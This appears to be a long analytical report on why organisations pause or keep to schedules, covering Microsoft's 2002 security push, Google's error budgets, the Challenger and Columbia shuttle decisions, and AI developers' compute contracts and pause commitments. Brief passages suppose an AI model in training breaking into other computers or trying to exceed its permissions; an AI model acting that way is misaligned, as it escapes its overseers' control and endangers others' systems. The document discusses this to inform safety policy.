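In 2001, worms such as Code Red and Nimda infected many machines running Microsoft software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all staff to put security before new features whenever the two conflicted. Within weeks the company halted feature development on Windows.

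*Inside the Windows security push* (2003), by Howard and Lipner, who both worked on security at Microsoft, describes how the Windows team halted its regular work for two months to examine the product's design, code and documentation for security faults. Training came first because many developers had never learned how attackers exploit ordinary programming mistakes. Teams then listed the ways an attacker could reach their part of the system, read through the code and tested their repairs. About 8,500 people took part.

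Managers had planned to spend February on this. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks and said it affected three products: the next server version of Windows, and large packages of fixes for Windows XP and Windows 2000. Gates later wrote that it lasted ten weeks. The accounts may differ because some teams finished later than others. By either account, the halt lasted about twice as long as planned, or longer.

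Press reports gave the cost as about $100 million. For 8,500 people, that is roughly $11,800 each for a two-month halt, or about $70,000 a year. This seems low for a software developer's pay, benefits and office space, so many people may have spent only part of their time on the push. The figure probably also leaves out the sales that Microsoft postponed by delaying its products. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, mentioned $200 million at the server product's launch, but MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) attributes that sum to the whole security programme.

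Microsoft released Windows Server 2003 on 24 April 2003, having originally hoped to do so in 2002. A halt of two or three months accounts for only part of the delay. The push also led Microsoft to leave more functions switched off by default, which gave attackers fewer ways in even where the code still had faults. eWeek's *New Security Rules to Raise Windows* described drastic changes to how new products would install and run, including a feature that asked customers how they intended to use the server.

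It is harder to tell how much security improved. By mid-September 2002 Microsoft had issued 48 security bulletins, each announcing one or more flaws, which put it on pace for about 68 that year, compared with 60 in 2001. MCPmag noted that the company was still releasing patches at full speed in the week Windows Server 2003 went on sale. But most of those bulletins concerned software that customers already had, which the push could not have improved until its fixes reached them. Microsoft was also looking harder for flaws, so it would have found more of them.

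Comparing successive products is more informative. Lipner and Howard later counted 24 serious bulletins for Windows Server 2003, about 60% fewer than the 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period after its release, although these are Microsoft's own figures. The push also missed at least one severe flaw, which was also present in Windows Server 2003 and which the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003. Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, told eWeek the company was struggling to find a good measure of security. Howard, writing for Microsoft some years later, called vulnerability counts the only concrete measure available. The halt probably made the next release safer, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of the permanent changes that followed.

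When teams went back to feature work, they kept many of the new practices. In 2004 Microsoft made them mandatory for most of its products, with security reviews at set points before release. Howard thought a large software company makes changes this big only when its leader orders them. An order from Gates could start the halt within weeks, but it did not define how secure Windows had to be before feature work could resume.

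### Google's error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes a more routine kind of override. Developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep a service running know that new releases often break things. To avoid arguing about each release, the two groups agree on a reliability target beforehand. The permitted shortfall from that target is called the error budget. Developers can release until they use up the budget, and then releases stop and the team works on reliability.

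Suppose the target is 99.9% over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes. A hypothetical month could go like this:

| Day | What happens | Downtime charged | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A faulty release takes the whole service down for 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 23.2 minutes |
| 12 | One request in ten fails for two hours | 12 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
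| 18 | A database fault takes the service down for 15 minutes | 15 minutes | −3.8 minutes |

On day 18 the team freezes releases. If it measures reliability over the most recent 30 days, the 20-minute failure drops out of the calculation at the end of day 35. The total then falls to 27 minutes, and releases can resume after a freeze of about 17 days. If the team instead starts a new budget every 30 days, it can release again on day 31, even if it has fixed nothing. The measuring period therefore affects how long a freeze lasts and how strong an incentive the team has to repair the service.

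The target matters even more. At 99%, the budget is 432 minutes, and this month would cause no freeze. At 99.99%, it is 4.3 minutes, and the first failure alone would use nearly five times that much. Managers who dislike freezes can avoid them by choosing a loose target, so the method works only if the target reflects what users need.

A sample policy in Google's 2018 workbook on the subject allows exceptions to a freeze. The team may still release urgent repairs and security fixes, since stopping them could make matters worse. It may also keep working on features if a company-wide network failure used up the budget, or if another team caused the problem and has already frozen its own releases. The chief technology officer settles disputes. The 2016 book is stricter about outside failures, and counts a network or data centre outage against the budget because everyone shares responsibility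 for keeping the service up.

A freeze mainly hurts the developers whose features are delayed, and their own releases often caused the failures. This gives them a reason to test more carefully while they still have budget left. The evidence that the method works comes largely from Google and companies that adopted it, so it is hard to say how much reliability it adds or how often senior managers make exceptions.

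### Rules, losers and the way back

| Case | Was there a rule beforehand? | Who bore the displacement? | How did normal work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Yes, in law, though officials chose which orders to rate | Horizon and Tepezza patients | Larger batches from April 2021, then a second manufacturer |
| Flu vaccine in 2009 | Contracts and advice, but no fixed point for switching | Mainly people waiting for pandemic vaccine | The new strain joined the seasonal vaccine |
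| Microsoft's security push | No, Gates gave an order | Microsoft and customers waiting for new versions | Teams returned to feature work with new security practices |
| Error budgets | Yes, a numerical target | Developers and users waiting for features | The service came back within its target |

A rule made in advance saves time in an emergency, but it can be fair or unfair to those it displaces. Operation Warp Speed could take Catalent's capacity within weeks because Congress had settled the legal question decades earlier. Horizon had no say. An error budget is also binding, but the developers who may lose release time help set the target. Microsoft had no such rule and still acted quickly because one person had enough authority over the whole Windows team. A company with divided leadership might have spent weeks arguing over the decision.

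Microsoft's halt had no agreed standard for ending, and it lasted about twice as long as planned, or longer. An error budget avoids that problem because the same number determines when the freeze starts and when it ends. But a service can get back within its target just because an old failure has dropped out of the calculation.

An AI cluster is easier to switch to urgent work than a vaccine factory. Engineers with a recent checkpoint can move processors to other work within hours and lose little progress. But the vaccine makers knew how many doses they needed to make and by when. AI developers often take people and machines off planned work to find out whether a model is dangerous or whether their defences are good enough, and nobody can say beforehand how many processor-hours that will take.

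In the vaccine cases, the displaced work was also harmless. Tepezza and seasonal flu vaccine were useful products that needed the same equipment as the urgent vaccine, and making more of either would have done no harm except to delay it. An AI developer, however, may be worried about the scheduled run itself. If a model in training can break into other computers, the developer cannot treat the run as the flu vaccine makers treated their seasonal batch, because the risk lasts as long as the run continues.

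Officials may use the DPA too readily because the burden falls on others. When they rated a vaccine order, the whole country benefited, but Horizon and its patients bore the burden. A developer that halts its own training bears much of the burden itself, so it is more likely to halt too rarely than too often.

Microsoft's push is the closest parallel of the four, because the product itself was the problem and the people who built it had to repair it. Anthropic's reassignment of technical staff in 2026 is similar in that respect. But Microsoft's developers could read the Windows code line by line and usually correct a fault where they found it. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights this way, so a developer must rely more on testing, which can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

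An error budget works only for failures that are frequent, measurable and individually tolerable. An AI developer could use one for small lapses, such as a model trying to exceed its permissions, and freeze new deployments when the number of attempts per million tasks passes an agreed limit. It could not sensibly budget for one theft of its most dangerous model every ten years, because a freeze after the theft would come too late to prevent the harm.

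## Why do organisations keep to a schedule after a warning?

Microsoft halted feature work on Windows within weeks because its chairman ordered it, but many organisations discuss a warning and then carry on as planned. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers advised NASA, the American space agency, not to launch the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather. NASA launched it the next morning, and it broke apart after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven, after managers declined to get pictures of possible damage to its wing.

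Researchers often use one of three mechanisms to explain why organisations keep to a schedule after a warning. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Structural inertia is the difficulty reliable organisations have in changing how they work. Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept a warning sign as ordinary. It helps to know which mechanism is involved because the remedies differ. Bringing in a new decision-maker may cure escalation, but it will do little if everyone in the organisation believes the fault is harmless.

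### Escalation of commitment

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment, in which 240 business students played the financial officer of a company with falling earnings. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for development. The other half read that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw results for the next five years, in which either the chosen division had done badly while the other recovered, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

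Students who had made a bad choice themselves gave the chosen division $13.07 million on average, or 65% of the money. Students who had inherited a bad choice gave it $9.43 million. When the division had done well, the averages were $9.18 million from students who had chosen it and $8.35 million from students who had inherited the choice. Being responsible for the first decision therefore added about $3.6 million after a failure and only $0.8 million after a success.

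Staw explained escalating commitment as self-justification. Someone who has made a losing decision can put off admitting it by investing more, and if the investment recovers, the first decision will look sound. In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), he described how this can become a cycle, because people who have suffered a setback can often hope to win back their losses by committing more to the same course.

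The evidence for escalation is the gap in funding between students who saw the same figures and differed only in whether they had made the first choice themselves. The experiment does not prove that any particular student made a mistake, because a struggling division might well need the money more. Even the students with no responsibility for the first choice gave a struggling division slightly more than they gave a successful one.

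Attempts to repeat the result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's text to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, excluding those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Responsibility made no detectable difference. Participants put more money into the division that was doing well, whereas Staw's students had put more into the one doing badly. But Staw had also asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, and the Polish team left out this step. If self-justification drives the effect, the omission could have weakened it.

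FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists this failed replication alongside one with mixed results. The more recent *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) used methods registered in advance and found partial support for Staw.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of several decades of research on escalation, the tendency to keep committing to a failing course of action. It groups the possible causes into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, the social setting and the structure of the organisation. On average, people escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision, when they had already spent more, and when they stood to gain personally from a project that was bad for their employer. A meta-analysis is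 better evidence than any single experiment, though it can exaggerate an effect if studies that found no effect went unpublished. Responsibility probably makes people more likely to continue, but the size of the effect seems to depend a lot on the setting.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) examined why managers persist with failing new products. It found that people could escalate their commitment to a product even when they had no part in the original decision. They started with a favourable belief about the product and gave too little weight to the bad news that followed. This limits how much it helps to have a different manager decide whether to continue. The new manager may have no pride at stake but may still inherit the optimistic forecast. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this remedy in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it.

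Giving the decision to a committee does not necessarily help either. *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001) used a modified version of Staw's case and found that groups of three allocated more to a failing course of action than individuals did. The difference appeared only after several decisions in a row, and long projects involve roughly that kind of sequence.

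Some apparent escalation may not be a mistake, since a nearly finished project can be worth completing whatever its sunk cost. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a computer model in which managers spend beyond the point where benefits equal costs without making any decision error. This could happen if progress reports arrive three months late, because a manager who responds sensibly to each one will keep spending for three months after the project has stopped being worthwhile. An outsider who later compares the spending with the true state of the project would think the manager was stubborn. Telling escalation from reasonable persistence requires knowing what the manager knew at the time and what the remaining work was expected to cost and produce.

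### Structural inertia

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman published *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, which explains resistance to change without supposing that anyone is protecting a past decision. They start from the premise that customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that are reliable, meaning they produce the same quality time after time, and accountable, meaning they can explain how they used their resources and why they acted as they did. Organisations that lack these qualities are more likely to fail.

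To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to reproduce its structure every day, with the same people holding the same authority and following much the same procedures. Standard routines and a general belief that they are right make this possible, but they also make the organisation hard to change. On this account, competition removes unreliable organisations over time, and the inertia of those that remain is a by-product of the qualities that let them survive.

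Hannan and Freeman defined inertia relative to an organisation's surroundings, so an organisation that reorganises constantly can still be inert if its surroundings change faster. They also distinguished an organisation's outer parts from its core, which consists of its stated mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. Changing the core is dangerous for a while, even if the change would eventually help, because the old routines have gone and the new ones do not work yet.

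The evidence on that last claim is mixed. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett found in 1993 that Finnish newspapers were more likely to close after major changes, but an earlier study of American airlines by Kelly and Amburgey found no such increase.

The theory concerns changes in an organisation's structure, and postponing one launch does not change that structure. NASA often postponed shuttle launches. It had put off Challenger's flight three times and called off one attempt on the day, 27 January, because of a stuck hatch bolt and then high winds. The theory does suggest that organisations act on some warnings much more easily than others. NASA had a wind limit, so when the wind exceeded it, the launch team knew what to do and nobody had to defend the decision. If no such rule covers a warning, someone has to propose a new limit and find a person with the authority to impose it, perhaps with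 only hours to go, so an organisation that readily stops for dangers it expects can still be bad at stopping for new ones.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the third explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She wanted to know how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had come to accept a fault they had known about for years.

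Each shuttle booster was built in sections. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint against hot gas. Each ring was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Gas was not supposed to reach the rings at all, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches.

Vaughan found that the same sequence recurred over the following years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger and formally reported it as an increased risk. They investigated, found a cause and gathered evidence about how much damage the joint could tolerate. The organisation then officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. In this case, tests indicated that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches, so a loss of 0.053 inches seemed comfortably within the limit. When erosion returned in 1984, the engineers already had a standard for judging it acceptable.

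In January 1985 soot got past a primary ring. That April, in a similar joint at the booster's nozzle, the gas eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches, well outside the earlier limit, and began to damage the secondary. The engineers concluded that the primary ring had never sealed properly and that a leak test had missed the fault, so they decided to test at higher pressure. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, placed a formal constraint on further launches, but its booster manager waived the constraint for each later flight.

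At every stage, people compared the latest damage with the damage they had accepted before, and mostly no longer with the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan's central claim is that they did this while following the rules. They tested, wrote reports and took the results to review meetings. Pressure over money and dates influenced what seemed normal to them. Senior officials had little chance of noticing the pattern because each level of management saw only a summary of the work below it.

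The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, thought the reasoning was plainly bad. He argued that if the design allows no erosion, then erosion shows that engineers do not understand the joint, and the part of the ring that remains intact is not a safety margin. He compared relying on earlier successes to Russian roulette. Shuttles had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger's last flight, but even with a 5% chance of losing the shuttle on each flight, the probability of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.95²⁴, or about 29%.

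Feynman's criticism and Vaughan's theory are compatible, since he was judging the argument and she was explaining why competent people found it convincing. Her theory is harder to test, because it came from close study of one case whose ending she knew, and because most technical work involves accepting small departures from a design. A vehicle grounded until every part behaved exactly as planned would never fly. Normalization is a problem when the group's confidence grows faster than the evidence for accepting a fault.

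### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. They worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings. At about 8:45 that evening, Florida time, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center joined a teleconference.

After the launch of January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, the engineers had found more soot beyond the primary rings than on any other flight. A joint needs to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, but in laboratory tests a compressed ring at 75°F took 2.4 seconds to spring back and restore contact, and a ring at 50°F had not done so after ten minutes.

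This evidence had gaps. Soot had also got past a primary ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Small-scale tests with other gases had shown no leakage at 30°F. Most importantly, the engineers could not calculate the temperature at which a joint would fail. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, therefore recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, to stay within past experience.

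NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, pointed out that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a hold. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they would have to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason then consulted only the other three managers, and Lund changed his mind.

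When the teleconference resumed, another of the four, Joe Kilminster, told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. His reasons included the margin for erosion and the expectation that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. No engineer in Utah objected on the call. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed and faxed it. Mulloy and his superior from Marshall did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision that there had been a dispute.

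In preflight reviews, NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready, and its managers challenged any weakness in the case for flying. That night they challenged the case for waiting just as hard. Lund later testified that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the booster would not work, and could not do it. This reversed the burden of proof, so gaps in the data that would normally have been a reason to wait became a reason to launch.

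The engineers also had better evidence than they showed. The presidential Rogers Commission found that they had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which occurred at a wide range of temperatures, although flights without damage were just as informative. All four flights with joints below 65°F had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If seven of 23 flights had damage and temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven is about 0.4% (35 ÷ 8,855). The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the commission chose the 65°F dividing line after seeing the data.

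In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F and around 2% at 60°F, so waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. A replacement shuttle cost about $1.7 billion, which made the delay worth nearly $190 million, not counting the seven lives. A short delay would have cost far less. Nobody at the teleconference did this calculation, and it would have required extrapolating a long way, because the forecast was so far below the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

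### A gamble or a mistake?

The Rogers Commission judged that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol was then negotiating its next booster contract. McDonald and Boisjoly described the decision similarly for the rest of their lives. On this view, managers knew the launch was dangerous and took the risk for commercial reasons and to keep to the schedule.

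Vaughan began with a similar suspicion but came to reject it. She found no sign that the NASA managers had broken a rule or believed they were risking the crew. An accident would obviously harm the programme and their careers more than another day's delay. Mulloy's complaint about a new rule was reasonable by the agency's standards, since Thiokol had certified the booster for earlier cold weather without any such limit and its charts were weak by NASA's usual standards. Vaughan also thought the managers had followed normal practice by not reporting the dispute higher up.

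Vaughan's theory explains very well why the O-rings were still flying in 1986. Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection also supports her, since someone determined to gamble would hardly have offered the contractor a veto. Her theory explains less well the private half-hour in which four managers set aside the engineers' advice without any new data, because by then the engineers had stopped regarding the fault as normal. An hour earlier, one of those managers, Lund, had recommended against launching. He may have come to believe that the launch was safe, or he may have decided that he could not defend his doubts to an angry customer.

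Escalation does not fully explain the final decision either. Thiokol had designed the joint and had reason to defend it, but the engineers who shared that responsibility were the ones who wanted to wait. The history of waivers looks more like escalation than the final decision does. Inertia explains part of what happened that night, since NASA had a rule for wind but none for O-ring temperature.

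All these judgements come from people who knew that the shuttle had exploded. Psychologists call the resulting distortion hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than those who weren't, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Accident reports are vulnerable to this bias because investigators start from the failure and look for the warnings that came before it. They rarely count similar warnings about parts that never failed. The shuttle had thousands of components whose failure could destroy it, and managers heard concerns about many of them. But hindsight doesn't explain everything here, because the engineers gave their warning, with the correct mechanism, before the launch.

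NASA halted shuttle flights for 32 months. The Rogers Commission recommended a new joint with independent oversight of the redesign, a safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency, and a flight rate that matched NASA's resources. It also called for stricter control over waivers and launch constraints, and for recordings of the main pre-launch meetings.

### Columbia and the Node 2 date

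On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank, struck the front edge of the shuttle's left wing and made a hole in it. As Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle.

By then, the foam problem had gone on longer than the O-ring problem had. NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris that could hit the shuttle. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents after each flight, and managers came to regard them as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large piece from the same part of the tank dented a booster. Managers asked for an analysis but let the next shuttle fly first, and they later postponed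 the analysis deadline until after Columbia's launch.

NASA's schedule was tight because it had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. The station was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress were watching to see whether NASA could deliver on time. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the launch date. Columbia's science mission had nothing to do with the station, but if NASA treated the foam strike as a serious fault, it would have to fix the problem before the next flight, and the Node 2 date would slip.

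The Board concluded that this pressure had influenced managers' decisions. Some managers denied feeling it, though many of their staff said they felt it. Linda Ham, who led the team managing Columbia's mission, was due to help manage the next launch. In an email during the flight, she called the earlier reasons for flying with the foam problem "lousy". The Board found that she was at least partly concerned with what the weakness of those reasons meant for the next launch.

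Photo analysts noticed the strike the day after launch. They could not see the damage, so the head of their group asked for pictures from military satellites or telescopes. Over the next few days, engineers made two more requests through other channels, and the Defense Department began looking into what it could do. On 22 January, Ham tried to find out from other managers who needed the pictures, but she did not ask the team of engineers assessing the damage. No one she contacted could name an official requirement, and she cancelled the request.

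Managers would get pictures only if the engineers could show that they were necessary, but the engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious. Without them, the engineers used a computer program meant for much smaller debris. The foam was about 400 times the volume of the pieces used to calibrate the program. The engineers concluded that the shuttle was probably safe but reported large uncertainties, most of which were left out of the summary that mission managers heard. The Board saw the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986, with engineers having to prove that a situation was unsafe.

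Ham also believed that nothing could be done about serious damage in orbit, so in the threshold calculation for halts, she took d, the chance that acting would fix the problem, to be close to zero. If she had been right, the pictures would have been worth little for this flight. But when the Board asked NASA to study the question, it found that it could perhaps have prepared another shuttle, Atlantis, in time to rescue the crew if managers had discovered the damage within the first week. A rescue would have been risky, and NASA did the study knowing exactly what had gone wrong. Even so, a small chance of saving seven people would have justified asking for a few photographs.

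NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but hardly spoke, and they did little to change the outcome. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, so they depended on the managers whose decisions they were supposed to question. They also lacked the engineers and data to do their own analysis. After Challenger, NASA had set up the headquarters safety office that the Rogers Commission asked for, but it had no direct authority over safety staff inside the shuttle programme.

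The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and sole power to grant waivers from technical requirements. It also asked NASA to adopt a flight schedule consistent with its resources and to routinely photograph every shuttle in orbit. This last change was a sensible answer to inertia, because engineers no longer had to prove that photographs were needed. When flights resumed in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank but missed the shuttle, and NASA halted flights for another year.

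Columbia fits the theory of normalization better than Challenger does, because many of those involved still regarded foam as a maintenance problem while the shuttle was in orbit. The Board said so itself, but Vaughan helped write that part of its report, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

### Signs in the record of a decision

The two accidents suggest what to look for in the minutes, emails and approvals behind a decision to keep to a schedule. Each mechanism leaves somewhat different traces in these records. The comparison should also include two rival explanations, that the organisation knowingly gambled or that it was reasonable to continue.

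| Explanation | Signs in its favour | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment | The people who approved the plan also approve continuing it, and they cite money already spent or their own earlier judgement | People with no part in the plan reach the same conclusion from the same data |
| Structural inertia | Familiar problems stop the work easily, while a new kind of warning leads to arguments about whose job it is or which rule applies | A clear rule covered the warning, and someone set it aside |
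| Normalization of deviance | Earlier reviews accepted similar anomalies, each measured against the last one, and waivers became routine | The problem is new, or staff still treat each case as an emergency |
| Knowing gamble | Decision-makers admit the danger in private and keep it from those who could stop the work | They discuss the danger openly and give someone else a real veto |
| Reasonable persistence | A forecast written before the decision compares the remaining costs and benefits, and says what would change the plan | The reasons appear only after the decision |

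More than one mechanism in the table can apply to the same decision. Foam strikes had a history of normalization, and the requests for pictures then met inertia because they had not come through an official channel. The burden of proof was reversed in both accidents, so a reversal is good evidence that a schedule is influencing a decision, but it does not show which mechanism is responsible. The history before the warning is usually more informative about the mechanism than the final meeting.

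Comparing decisions over time can also help to isolate the effect of the schedule. If a team investigates a fault thoroughly when the launch is six months away but accepts a similar fault in the final week, the date is a likely reason. The comparison should include decisions that turned out well. If an organisation ignored ten warnings and had one accident, it made the same kind of decision ten times, but investigators will normally report on only one.

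## What ties AI developers to their training and release plans?

AI developers must pay their suppliers for machines whether or not they use them for training, and they need new models to earn that money before rivals take their customers. They seldom have a public deadline as binding as the one NASA was protecting in 2003, which it had promised to the White House and Congress.

### Paying for machines either way

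In a typical long-term capacity contract, the developer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years. The supplier can borrow against that promise to build data centres, and the developer gets a lower price and a more certain supply. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements and owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large sums "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Zvi quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

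The largest commitments, with amounts from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, differ in how firm they are:

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Lease of computing equipment |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Cloud hosting, with large payments due whatever the usage |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia chips into 2029, with a right to leave on notice from early 2027 |
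| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Cloud services to April 2036, with large payments due whatever the usage |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to about $86 billion | Nvidia chips, to 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Cloud services, with large payments due whatever the usage |

Anthropic has committed to pay $900.9 billion in all, including about $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or roughly $2.7 billion every two weeks. Leaving machines idle for two weeks would hardly change what it owes, so the contracts tie Anthropic to its schedule only indirectly, by making it depend on future sales. Based on IBTimes UK's figures, its payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion.

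Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

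Even so, a delay of a few weeks would not endanger Anthropic. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That would cover about two years of payments at the first year's rate, even without any sales. The pressure will increase later in the decade, when the bills are larger.

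One financing agreement ties the company to its sales more directly. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are debt that can convert into shares. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, UA.News reported. On the full $42 billion, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year. A delay could cause this extra cost if it reduced sales enough, whereas it would not cause the rent on an idle machine.

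OpenAI's commitments are harder to add up. Sam Altman, its chief executive, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The $800 billion gap does not mean that OpenAI had cancelled that much in contracts, because the two figures cover different periods and the first included looser arrangements, such as a letter of intent with the chip maker Nvidia. Neither figure includes anything OpenAI has signed since.

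A developer could avoid long contracts by renting compute for shorter periods, but it would pay more. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

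### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. EconoTimes reported that the company warned these duties may conflict with its financial performance and so affect the value of its shares.

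In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not limit themselves in the same way, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. NDTV reports that Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft, and warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

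These warnings are limited evidence. The finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of. A warning that safety measures could slow the company down does not show that they have reduced its sales. Anthropic did, however, report the pretraining delay as something that had happened. Publishing these warnings may make future pauses easier, since people who buy the shares can't easily claim they weren't told.

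Anthropic's shareholders could not readily vote the board out over a pause, either. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. But Anthropic still needs investors' goodwill. For example, if it misses the revenue conditions on the Broadcom notes, Broadcom may convert them into shares at 85% of the market price, so Anthropic would have to give up a larger stake if its share price fell.

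AI developers are most strongly tied to their training and release plans when investors' expectations depend on a steady supply of new models. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

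If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a six-week delay could remove nearly a quarter of that period. Anthropic loses those six weeks of revenue for good if a rival's release ends the period. But if Anthropic's own next model ends it and is also six weeks late, the company mostly earns the same money later.

### Rivals and the promise to pause

Anthropic once made the opposite kind of commitment, a promise to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy of September 2023 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. An explanation of the 2023 policy, titled *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, acknowledged that the company might have to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. The pause was meant as an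 incentive to solve the safety problem, because doing so would allow the company to resume scaling up.

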